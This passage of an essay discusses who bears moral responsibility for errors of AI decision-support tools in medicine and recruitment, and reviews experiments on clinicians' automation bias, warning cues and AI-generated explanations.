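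Standards make it easier to identify fault. If designers agree that they must test a tool on the kinds of people it will assess, a designer who skips the test is at fault even if she did not foresee the particular harm. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson criticises the debate for concentrating on algorithms and their opacity. She treats accountability as a social practice, so making a model easier to understand would not by itself create accountability.

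In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. She returned to them as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues' *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022):

- **Many hands.** So many people and components contribute to a system that it is hard to find whose fault caused a harm.
- **Bugs.** People treat software errors as natural hazards for which nobody is to blame.
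- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own their software but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a standard example of the problem of many hands. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims about reliability, which made it hard to blame any single person. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety.

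Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises these barriers. Developers often build on models that other companies trained for general use, so the people who adapt a model may know little about its data. Errors are also easier to excuse. If a developer promises that a skin-cancer tool will be right 94% of the time and it is, the developer can call every misdiagnosis expected.

A developer can be at fault for a tool's errors even when its overall accuracy is exactly what the developer promised. Suppose the tool makes 60 errors in 1,000 patients, and 40 of them affect the 100 patients with dark skin. The tool is then right for about 98% of the other patients but only 60% of those with dark skin. A developer who never checked for such a difference is at fault, even if the total number of errors was predictable.

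### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, and Lang and colleagues summarise his argument as follows:

1. People often cannot predict or control systems that go on learning while in use.
2. A person is morally responsible for what a system does only if people can sufficiently predict and control it.
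3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such systems cause.

The first premise doesn't fit every decision-support system. Ziethmann, Elia and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision support systems at the intersection of technology and ethics*, note that auditors can currently assess only models that have finished training on a fixed dataset. Such a clinical tool does not change between patients, and its makers can measure its error rate in advance, though it may still be too opaque for anyone to predict a particular error.

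The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a special responsibility gap, and his best-known example challenges the second premise. We regularly hold pet owners responsible for damage their animals do, even when the owners could neither control nor foresee it. This shows that people can owe repair for harm they couldn't control, but not that they deserve blame for it. An owner whose well-trained dog unexpectedly bites a visitor may owe an apology and the medical costs without having done anything wrong.

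Matthias also had in mind machines that act by themselves. In decision support, a person signs the decision, so there is always someone to hold responsible. That creates the opposite danger, that the person who signs will take blame that others deserve.

### Moral crumple zones and the perfectly calibrated doctor

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

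Filling a responsibility gap carelessly can create a crumple zone. If a hospital insists that somebody must be responsible and the software cannot be, the doctor is the obvious candidate. Lang and colleagues object to this reasoning by elimination. If a decision was a collaboration, there is reason to doubt that one collaborator should bear all the blame. Wiliński and Ranisch likewise warn in *Meaningful Responsibilisation* that medical staff may become scapegoats for outcomes that AI causes.

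In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a colleague also object that doctors now have to know when to trust a tool and when to override it, although even its creators may not be able to explain its output. Myers calls the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Patil warns that this expectation makes doctors hesitate and threatens patient care, according to a University of Texas at Austin news release that Healthcare in Europe reprinted as *Who is to blame for errors of medical AI?* The JAMA Health Forum article predicts that medical liability will fall on whomever society considers at fault, and mock-jury studies have since begun to test this.

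A doctor who always knew when to rely on an AI tool would not need it. After a bad outcome, though, it is easy to expect that perfect judgment without noticing, and to blame the doctor for following bad advice or overriding good advice. It is fairer to judge her by what a competent doctor with the same information and workload could have done.

Doctors still have a duty to question recommendations. German trainee doctors in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* agreed that "The LLM said so" does not justify a decision (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots). They also said they felt relieved when such a model supported them, although their professional responsibility had not changed. This relief is a risk, since the students in Skitka's study made more errors of both kinds when they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility.

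Patil and Myers want hospitals to help doctors learn when and how to use AI, instead of judging each doctor's performance. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a complementary proposal for tools to display their uncertainty so that clinicians need not constantly second-guess them. This would help only if a tool's confidence matched its accuracy, and the imaginary radiologist's tool was highly confident but wrong.

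### Someone chose to deploy the tool

The most direct reply to Matthias is that a person or organisation decided to use the system. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the result. If a hospital uses software to run a lottery for scarce treatment, its staff are as responsible for the allocation as if they had chosen the patients by throwing darts at a board.

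Lang and colleagues accept this for the lottery, where the staff have already decided how to allocate treatment and the machine only carries out the decision. They think the radiologist's position is different because he compares his own judgement with the tool's to decide what to do. They add that in real hospitals, committees and review boards often contribute to important decisions, so there may be no single delegator.

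Another reply relies on professional standards. Factories accept a small proportion of defective goods, and if a tool misdiagnoses 2.5% of patients, a hospital might likewise argue that this rate is tolerable and no one has done wrong. Lang and colleagues object that the hospital would be assuming what it needs to prove, that meeting the accepted standard is morally enough.

Both replies are partly right, but they show less than their supporters claim. A hospital that chooses a tool is responsible for accepting the tool's error rate, and may be able to defend that choice by showing that its doctors made more errors without the tool. Because it made the choice, the hospital must also answer to patients harmed by the tool's errors. But the choice does not make the hospital or the radiologist culpable for each error, in the sense that they should have acted differently in that case.

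### Several gaps instead of one

People disagree partly because they use "responsibility" to mean several things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separate culpability from three other forms of responsibility. Moral accountability is a person's duty to explain her actions to others, and public accountability is the corresponding duty of officials to citizens. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm.

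The radiologist may not be culpable, but he can still tell the family what he saw, what the tool recommended and why he followed it. The hospital can investigate whether the tool misses other tumours of the same kind. The case therefore leaves a real gap in culpability, but people can close the other gaps.

Lang and colleagues divide responsibility differently, by the duties that an opaque medical tool makes harder to fulfil. They propose that the hospital and its staff explain recommendations to patients and answer for past harm, while the developers and their companies anticipate where errors will occur and prevent past errors from recurring.

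Lang and colleagues call this "shared responsibilisation", meaning that people voluntarily take responsibility for something that is not strictly their fault. The radiologist would tell the patient that he relied on a tool that is rarely wrong, that his decision caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might compensate the family even if it does not consider the error malpractice. The company would study the error and improve the model. All of them chose to build, buy or use a tool whose errors nobody could fully explain, and Lang and colleagues argue that this choice gives them reason to share responsibility for the harm.

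They say that taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy, and that declining to do so is wrong but not blameworthy. This seems too generous to a company that sells diagnostic software. Correcting a product that has harmed someone looks like an ordinary business duty, and a company that refuses seems blameworthy. Wiliński and Ranisch argue that a doctor should take responsibility because of her expertise and her professional role, which already includes obligations to the patient. A software company has no such relationship with the patient, so its duty needs another basis, such as its control over the design and the money it earns from sales.

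Philosophers also disagree about whether an unfilled responsibility gap is a reason to reject a tool. Lang and colleagues side with Christian List, who holds that we should tolerate new AI systems only if we can fill their responsibility gaps. Simpson and Müller, writing about military AI, argue that large enough benefits can justify leaving a gap. Suppose doctors working alone miss 20 cancers in a group of patients, and doctors with a tool miss 12. Rejecting the tool so that there is always someone to blame would leave eight more people with a missed cancer. That is a strong argument against allowing a tool only when someone can be blamed for its errors, but it doesn't excuse a hospital from explaining and repairing the 12 remaining errors.

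### Why sharing responsibility is difficult

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, expect AI to spread responsibility over more people, and think a responsibility gap results when this is managed badly. Hospitals already face the problem of shared responsibility. In Germany, the attending physician, the head of department, the hospital or all of them may have to answer for a poor outcome, depending on their contracts. The risk is that everyone expects somebody else to act, as bystanders sometimes do in an emergency.

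A hospital can reduce that risk by assigning every duty to a named person before it starts using a tool. Published guidance does not always specify who holds each duty. When Ziethmann and colleagues tabulated the duties in a 2021 statement on AI by the ethics commission of the German Medical Association, they entered a question mark for who maintains and protects the systems and who audits the use of data. The statement also refers to "the manufacturer" as if one party collected the data, trained the model and built the application.

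Some proposals would extend responsibility to the scientists whose research underlies a tool. In *Suspended responsibility*, Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) asked members of a research consortium that develops machine learning for healthcare about the later effects of their work. The members pointed out that other people take over their results and use them in clinics elsewhere, often much later. They also described tensions within science. Willem and colleagues call the outcome a "suspension of responsibility".

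The obstacles the consortium describes are real, although one consortium can't represent all researchers and people have an interest in describing their own responsibility as small. Years after publishing a method, a scientist usually cannot inspect the hospital's data or withdraw the product. But when she publishes, she can accurately describe the data she used and the method's known failures, and it is reasonable to hold her to that.

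Sharing responsibility can also make it harder for a patient to get an answer. In the focus groups of *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, some participants favoured sharing accountability among developers, health systems and clinicians, while others worried that patients would not know who was responsible for their care. Patients interviewed for *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* mostly wanted to know who would help them if a prediction was wrong. A hospital can meet both concerns by giving patients a single person to contact while the responsible parties divide the costs and corrections among themselves.

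*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* argues that placing responsibility on individual clinicians is unjust, and that software companies should accept a share of the moral responsibility and of the costs. One of the German trainees said that responsibility would be shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal responsibility for the accuracy it claimed. Liability law determines how much legal responsibility companies must accept, but a company can also accept it by contract.

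### Companies that design and sell the tools

The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019) that algorithms are not neutral, because their design favours some interests and values over others. She adds that design also determines who does what in a decision. She therefore holds a company accountable for the consequences if it designs an algorithm in a way that prevents users from taking responsibility.

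On Martin's view, a vendor has to show that its design lets the customer decide. It is not enough to say, as vendors commonly do, that the product only advises. If the screen shows a score without the facts behind it, and the vendor advertises the product as a way to avoid reading applications, the user has little to decide with. The customer can still be responsible under Martin's argument, because an employer can make even a well-designed tool impossible to question by cutting the time for each case.

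Responsibility can also become unclear inside the companies that use these tools. *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pazdera, 2026) describes managers who rely on a model's output, technical teams who treat ethical problems as technical ones, and boards that lack the knowledge to supervise either group. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how common this is. The OECD survey offers some support, since more than a quarter of managers who used such tools were unsure who was accountable for a wrong decision.

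A company may also outsource an ethical decision without noticing. In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) reviewed 45 publications on systems that help with ethical decisions or take them over. They distinguish tools that guide deliberation from tools that steer the user towards an outcome, and suggest that the effects depend on which kind a person uses. Possible benefits for the individual include better deliberation and greater autonomy. The possible harms to society are moral deskilling (the loss of skill in moral judgement), slower moral progress and responsibility gaps. Their framework brings together other scholars' claims, so its predictions still need testing.

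Much of that literature concerns software that openly gives moral advice. A recruitment score looks like a plain prediction, so the ethical decision inside it is easier to miss. If the score falls when an applicant has spent time out of work, somebody has in effect decided how to treat people who left a job to care for a relative.

### A recruiter with ninety seconds

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model on the records of past employees to predict who will stay in a job for three years. A vendor licenses the model and builds it into recruitment software. An employer buys the software, receives 300 applications for a post and gives its recruiter ninety seconds for each. One applicant scores 31 out of 100, mainly because of a two-year gap in her work history. She explains in her covering letter that she was nursing a parent, but the tool does not process letters, and the recruiter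 rejects the application before reaching hers.

**The developer** knew nothing about this applicant, but it knew, or could easily have found out, that employment gaps lowered the score and that its records did not give the reasons for them. It could have tested the model on people who had returned to work after caring for someone, or left gaps out of the model. It owes the applicant a correction of the model and the vendor a clear statement of this weakness.

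**The vendor** designed the screen, so it knew what the recruiter would see. It could have shown that the gap was the main reason for the low score, so that the recruiter knew what to look for in the letter. The vendor has a partial excuse if the developer hid the problem, but not if the vendor never asked about it. It owes the employer enough information to explain the score to the applicant. If it promised in its advertising that recruiters could work at this speed, it also shares responsibility for the ninety-second review.

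**The employer** knew about the time limit because it set it. If a proper reading takes six minutes, 300 applications need 30 hours. The employer allowed seven and a half. It could have paid for more time, sent a sample of low-scoring applications to a second reader, or asked the vendor how the tool treats gaps. Its position resembles that of Di Nucci's hospital, because it had already decided that most applications would not be read properly and let the tool's scores determine which ones. It owes the applicant an explanation and a fresh assessment, and referring her to the vendor does not fulfil that duty.

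**The recruiter** knew the score and knew she had not read the letter. She could not give every applicant six minutes, but she could have read ten low-scoring applications in full. That would have taken an hour and left about 80 seconds for each of the others. It might not have helped this applicant, but it could have revealed the problem with gaps and given her evidence to show her manager. She owes an honest account of what she did, including that she did not read the letter. If the employer tells the applicant only that "our recruiter made the decision", it puts the recruiter in a moral crumple zone.

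Several parties could have known more and acted differently, so there is no responsibility gap here. The employer bears the largest share of the responsibility because it had the most control over how people used the score.

Suppose instead that the developer had tested for gaps, and that the recruiter had read the letter and rejected the applicant for a sensible reason that turned out to be mistaken. Nobody would be culpable for this kind of mistake, which recruiters made long before they had software, but the applicant would still be entitled to hear the reason.

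Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between someone who must explain their conduct and a forum that can question and judge the explanation. A rejected applicant usually has no such forum. To give her one, the employer would have to tell her that it used the tool and name someone with the authority to reopen her application. It should also look for other applicants who received the same penalty. If 12 of the 300 applicants had similar gaps, reading those 12 applications properly would take 72 minutes.

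## Experiments with clinicians

A doctor's blame for following bad advice depends partly on how hard it was to recognise as bad. Researchers study this by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. Nearly all of these experiments are vignette studies, in which participants judge written or simulated cases, so no patient is at risk. They provide estimates of d from the earlier formula, a person's accuracy when the tool is wrong. Several also measure c, the person's accuracy when the tool is right. This is often lower than one might expect.

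### Wrong advice before chatbots

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. In most of the research, overall performance was better with a tool, but they warned that people often fail to recognise the new errors a tool can introduce. They proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one because of the tool. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues report in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that the rate in the medical studies ranged from 6% to 11%. They also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If 20 of 100 judgements would have been wrong anyway, bad advice would raise that to about 25.

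Doctors accept wrong computer output outside experiments too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The effect looks much larger in a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez includes in his review. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They thought the suggested ratings came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of the 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists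 were correct on only 20% of the mammograms, the moderately experienced on 25% and the very experienced on 46%.

With 30% of the suggestions wrong, these figures imply an overall accuracy of roughly 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

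Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists rate the same images without advice, so nobody knows how many of those errors they would have made anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes that comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, once with AI and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group was tiny, but here the AI's mark clearly changed what the less experienced readers concluded.

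### Physicians trained to question ChatGPT

Inexperience with AI might explain some of these errors. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

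Without knowing which advice each participant had received, three physicians scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

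These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, physicians in the flawed group named the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the other three. That is a large drop from 90.5%, although they still got most of those cases right.

One objection is that the trial may show the effect of wrong information from any source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may also mislead a doctor, and that would not be automation bias.

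The trial can't resolve this objection because it compared wrong advice only with right advice. The gap between the groups combines the harm done by the errors with the benefit of having the right answer on the screen. To separate these effects, researchers would need a third group that diagnosed the same cases with no advice. A fourth group would have to receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe they came from a colleague.

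Suppose physicians given wrong advice from ChatGPT get 62% of the sabotaged cases right. If physicians with no advice also get 62%, the errors did no harm, and the group that received them only missed out on the help that correct advice could have given. If the unaided physicians get 75% and those given the same wrong advice from a supposed colleague get 62%, wrong advice is harmful but its source makes no difference. There is evidence that doctors are too ready to believe software in particular only if the advice does less harm when attributed to a colleague, leaving accuracy at 70%, for example. Even then, the researchers would need to tell both groups that their adviser had the same track record, since it is reasonable to give more weight to a better source.

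The first part of the objection doesn't apply to every experiment. Skitka's experiment included students without an aid for comparison, and the readers of the brain scans served as their own comparison. None of the studies described here answers the second part, because none varied whether the wrong advice seemed to come from a person or a machine.

The distinction matters little to the patient, who is misdiagnosed either way, but it affects which remedy a hospital should choose. If doctors are just as easily misled by a confident colleague, a course on the weaknesses of AI is the wrong response. Even then, the hospital has reason to worry about the software, because a single fault in it can mislead every doctor who uses it.

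### Specialists who mostly kept their own opinion

Other specialists have proved harder to mislead. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction in view. AI improved their performance overall. Negative consultations, in which bad advice overturned a good first estimate, occurred at a rate of about 7%.

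The experts made half of their estimates under time pressure. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a number one has seen. Whether giving the prediction this much weight is a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. As they acknowledge, moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and people usually move only about 30% of the way.

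We also can't tell why a clinician changed their mind from the change alone. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a mammogram rating after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and about as often they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Trainees use the tool well when it prompts them to look again and they see the lesion, but not when they become more confident without looking.

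*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of low reliance. In the study, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience rated each of 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time. It was wrong on five of the 24 images.

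The advice barely changed the dermatologists' accuracy, which was 64% before they saw it and 65% afterwards. Copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79%. In the formula, c was about 0.70 and d about 0.44. Early-career dermatologists gained no more from the advice than established ones.

When dermatologists' first ratings were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%), which Küper and colleagues describe as high self-reliance. In the other 82 cases (14%), they changed to a wrong answer. When their first ratings were wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer in only 10% of cases. So the dermatologists were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice than to adopt one after right advice. The scoring may exaggerate this, because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a small shift toward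 the middle could turn a right answer into an error.

The reported rate of automation bias also depends heavily on the denominator. Those 82 cases are 14% of the cases in which bad advice could have overturned a right answer, but 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions. A hospital comparing a 7% rate in one study with a 14% rate in another should check that both use the same kind of denominator before concluding that one group of doctors was more gullible.

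Clinicians in a pilot experiment were much more accepting of AI recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the right ones, even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been correct.

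On average, the clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but they often accepted the wrong ones anyway. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a tool could therefore get reassuring answers while staff still accept bad advice.

It isn't clear why these results differ so much. The dermatologists and pathologists were specialists doing a familiar task, and they had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own. The nurses and physicians saw the recommendation together with the case, and Choudhury and colleagues say the task was not meant to test their ability to diagnose independently. Whether clinicians already have their own answer to defend may matter as much as their profession or training.

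### Whether good advice improves decisions

The dermatologists made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 1,245 cases they kept a wrong answer after the AI had given the right one, about 15 times the number of cases in which the AI led them to a wrong answer. Studies that report only automation bias leave out the errors that come from ignoring good advice.

In a 2024 trial, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. Sánchez reports that those with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 also saved little time, spending 519 seconds per case compared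 with 565 for the others.

This result is consistent with Grove and Meehl's argument. Physicians had access to a model that outscored them, yet they gained almost nothing from it. But the trial doesn't show that they should have copied its answers. The score gave credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model does at length and a busy physician may not bother to do, so some of the gap could reflect how thoroughly each wrote up the case.

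Results are better for treatment decisions. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial in which GPT-4 significantly improved physicians' performance on complex treatment decisions, though not beyond what the model achieved alone. The 2025 study tested whether physicians would change a decision they had already made. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and breathless after a walk. The patient was a white man in one version and a Black woman in the other. After answering each of four questions, the physicians saw GPT-4's response or asked it their own questions, and could then revise their answer.

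Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Much of the gain came from the first question, on what to do with the patient. Initially, only 12% of the physicians correctly chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department. About a quarter would have let the patient go home and return in a week. So physicians change their minds about treatment, and in this case the change would have protected the patient.

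The study has limits, most of which Goh and colleagues discuss. It used one case and had no comparison group that answered a second time without GPT-4. The physicians also had to spot a subtle abnormality on a heart tracing, while GPT-4 received a text that named it. Goh and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the improvement, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

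When they repeated their questions on the version of GPT-4 available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A clinic that had adopted the tool because of the original result would have been relying on advice the tool no longer consistently gave.

Trials of newer systems have started to move away from written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI listened to physicians talking with simulated patients and suggested diagnoses while the physicians were still asking questions. The researchers saw signs of overreliance here too. They conclude that such a tool's value may depend on how its output fits into the physician's reasoning as well as on the model's capability. They also cite recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more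 if they have been trained in AI. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had such training and did very well when the advice was sound, but the training did not protect them when the advice was wrong.

### Warning doctors when advice is doubtful

If general training isn't enough, a tool could warn doctors about particular recommendations. A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested this on 72 AI-trained physicians. They diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

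- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to set their expectations
- a rating of each recommendation's accuracy, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families

Physicians with the traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be negligible or nearly double the estimate. The result is still more promising than Skitka's from displaying the word "Verify", perhaps because that instruction was the same for every event, while the traffic-light cues helped physicians see where to look.

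There are three reasons for caution about using such lights in a hospital. First, the physicians had both cues or neither, so the trial can't show which one helped. Second, the traffic light gave the physicians a second opinion from three more models, so they may have improved because they had better information and not because they thought more critically. Third, researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's output. Another model has a good chance of spotting a planted error, but it may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, particularly if both were trained on similar material, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

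False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. If a tool errs in five of 100 cases, and the light turns red for four of those five and for ten of the 95 correct recommendations, ten of the 14 warnings are false. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much neglect of automation to false alarms, and doctors who see mostly false warnings may start to ignore them or reject good advice.

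### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Many critics of opaque tools want them to explain their recommendations. Experiments can partly settle whether explanations help doctors catch errors, but the two largest recent ones seem to have opposite results.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. The third gave a step-by-step account of how the findings led to the diagnosis, called a "chain of thought". The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place instead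 of inventing errors.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the bare diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the list of five, but either difference could be due to chance. The list's poor result is surprising because it is the format closest to ordinary clinical reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the headline figure, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 80% of the 20 cases in that format and on 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, a difference of one case. Radiologists who followed the advice on that case would have gained up to five percentage points in accuracy, and the step-by-step format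 beat the bare diagnosis by only 7.2. When Spitzer and colleagues allowed for decision time and the length of the texts, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. The radiologists may have benefited from slightly better advice as well as from the explanation.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the advice's quality. Participants saw a purpose-built model's predictions about photographs of skin, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The prediction was the same whichever explanation came with it.

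In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on two of them. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's output.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and a heat map of the areas that influenced it | +9.5 | −15.3 |
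| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and a written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's predictions, good or bad, without helping them tell which were which. People tended to trust even written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

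The written explanation still produced the highest accuracy, because the model was right on ten of the 12 photographs. If people react as they did here, it leads to more accurate answers than the bare prediction whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time. But accuracy is a crude measure for this task, because missing a melanoma is far worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one. Most of the benefit of AI assistance came from recognising harmless moles, and the figures imply a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

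In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. This task was much harder, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance added 21.5 percentage points. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. But physicians who read the explanations had a better sense of when they were right.

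Xu and colleagues report that the physicians, unlike the public, held up well when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's university department, calls expertise a "firewall". That seems too strong. The physicians were right in only about one case in nine, so bad advice could hardly have lowered their scores much. A better test would use conditions that physicians usually diagnose correctly. The same study offers firmer evidence for the value of experience, because medical students on the same task deferred more to wrong advice than the physicians did. The physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

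The two experiments may conflict less than they appear to. In the radiology study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis, and specialists could compare each step with the scan. In the dermatology study, a language model justified another model's prediction, whether it was right or wrong. When the prediction was wrong, the language model picked out features that could be made to fit. For one harmless mole, it cited mismatched halves as evidence of melanoma. A radiologist with 13 years' experience might have noticed that the evidence was thin, but a member of the public had no way to check it.

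An explanation therefore protects against error only when the person using it has the ability and time to check it. A persuasive but wrong explanation could even lead a doctor to mislead her patient in good faith.

### What vignette studies cannot show

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The error rate was two in 12 for the public in the dermatology study, five in 24 for the German dermatologists, 30% in the mammography experiment, half in both trials of AI-trained physicians, and 11 of 21 in the pilot with nurses. Researchers need many errors because they can test only a few cases per person, but the high error rates make the results difficult to apply elsewhere.

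The high rates of wrong advice in these experiments probably exaggerate the total harm and may understate how often doctors miss each error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that people are known to become more prone to automation bias as a tool becomes more accurate. Physicians have good reason to check the next recommendation if they have found two mistakes in the past hour, but not if they haven't seen one for months. In the Pakistani trial, half of the advice was deliberately wrong, and physicians gave a wrong first diagnosis in roughly 38% of those cases, which comes to 19 errors in every 100 cases overall. If a better tool were wrong in only five of 100 cases, and its users trusted it so much that they missed 60% of its mistakes, there would be only three errors, even though each mistake would be more likely to get past the doctor.

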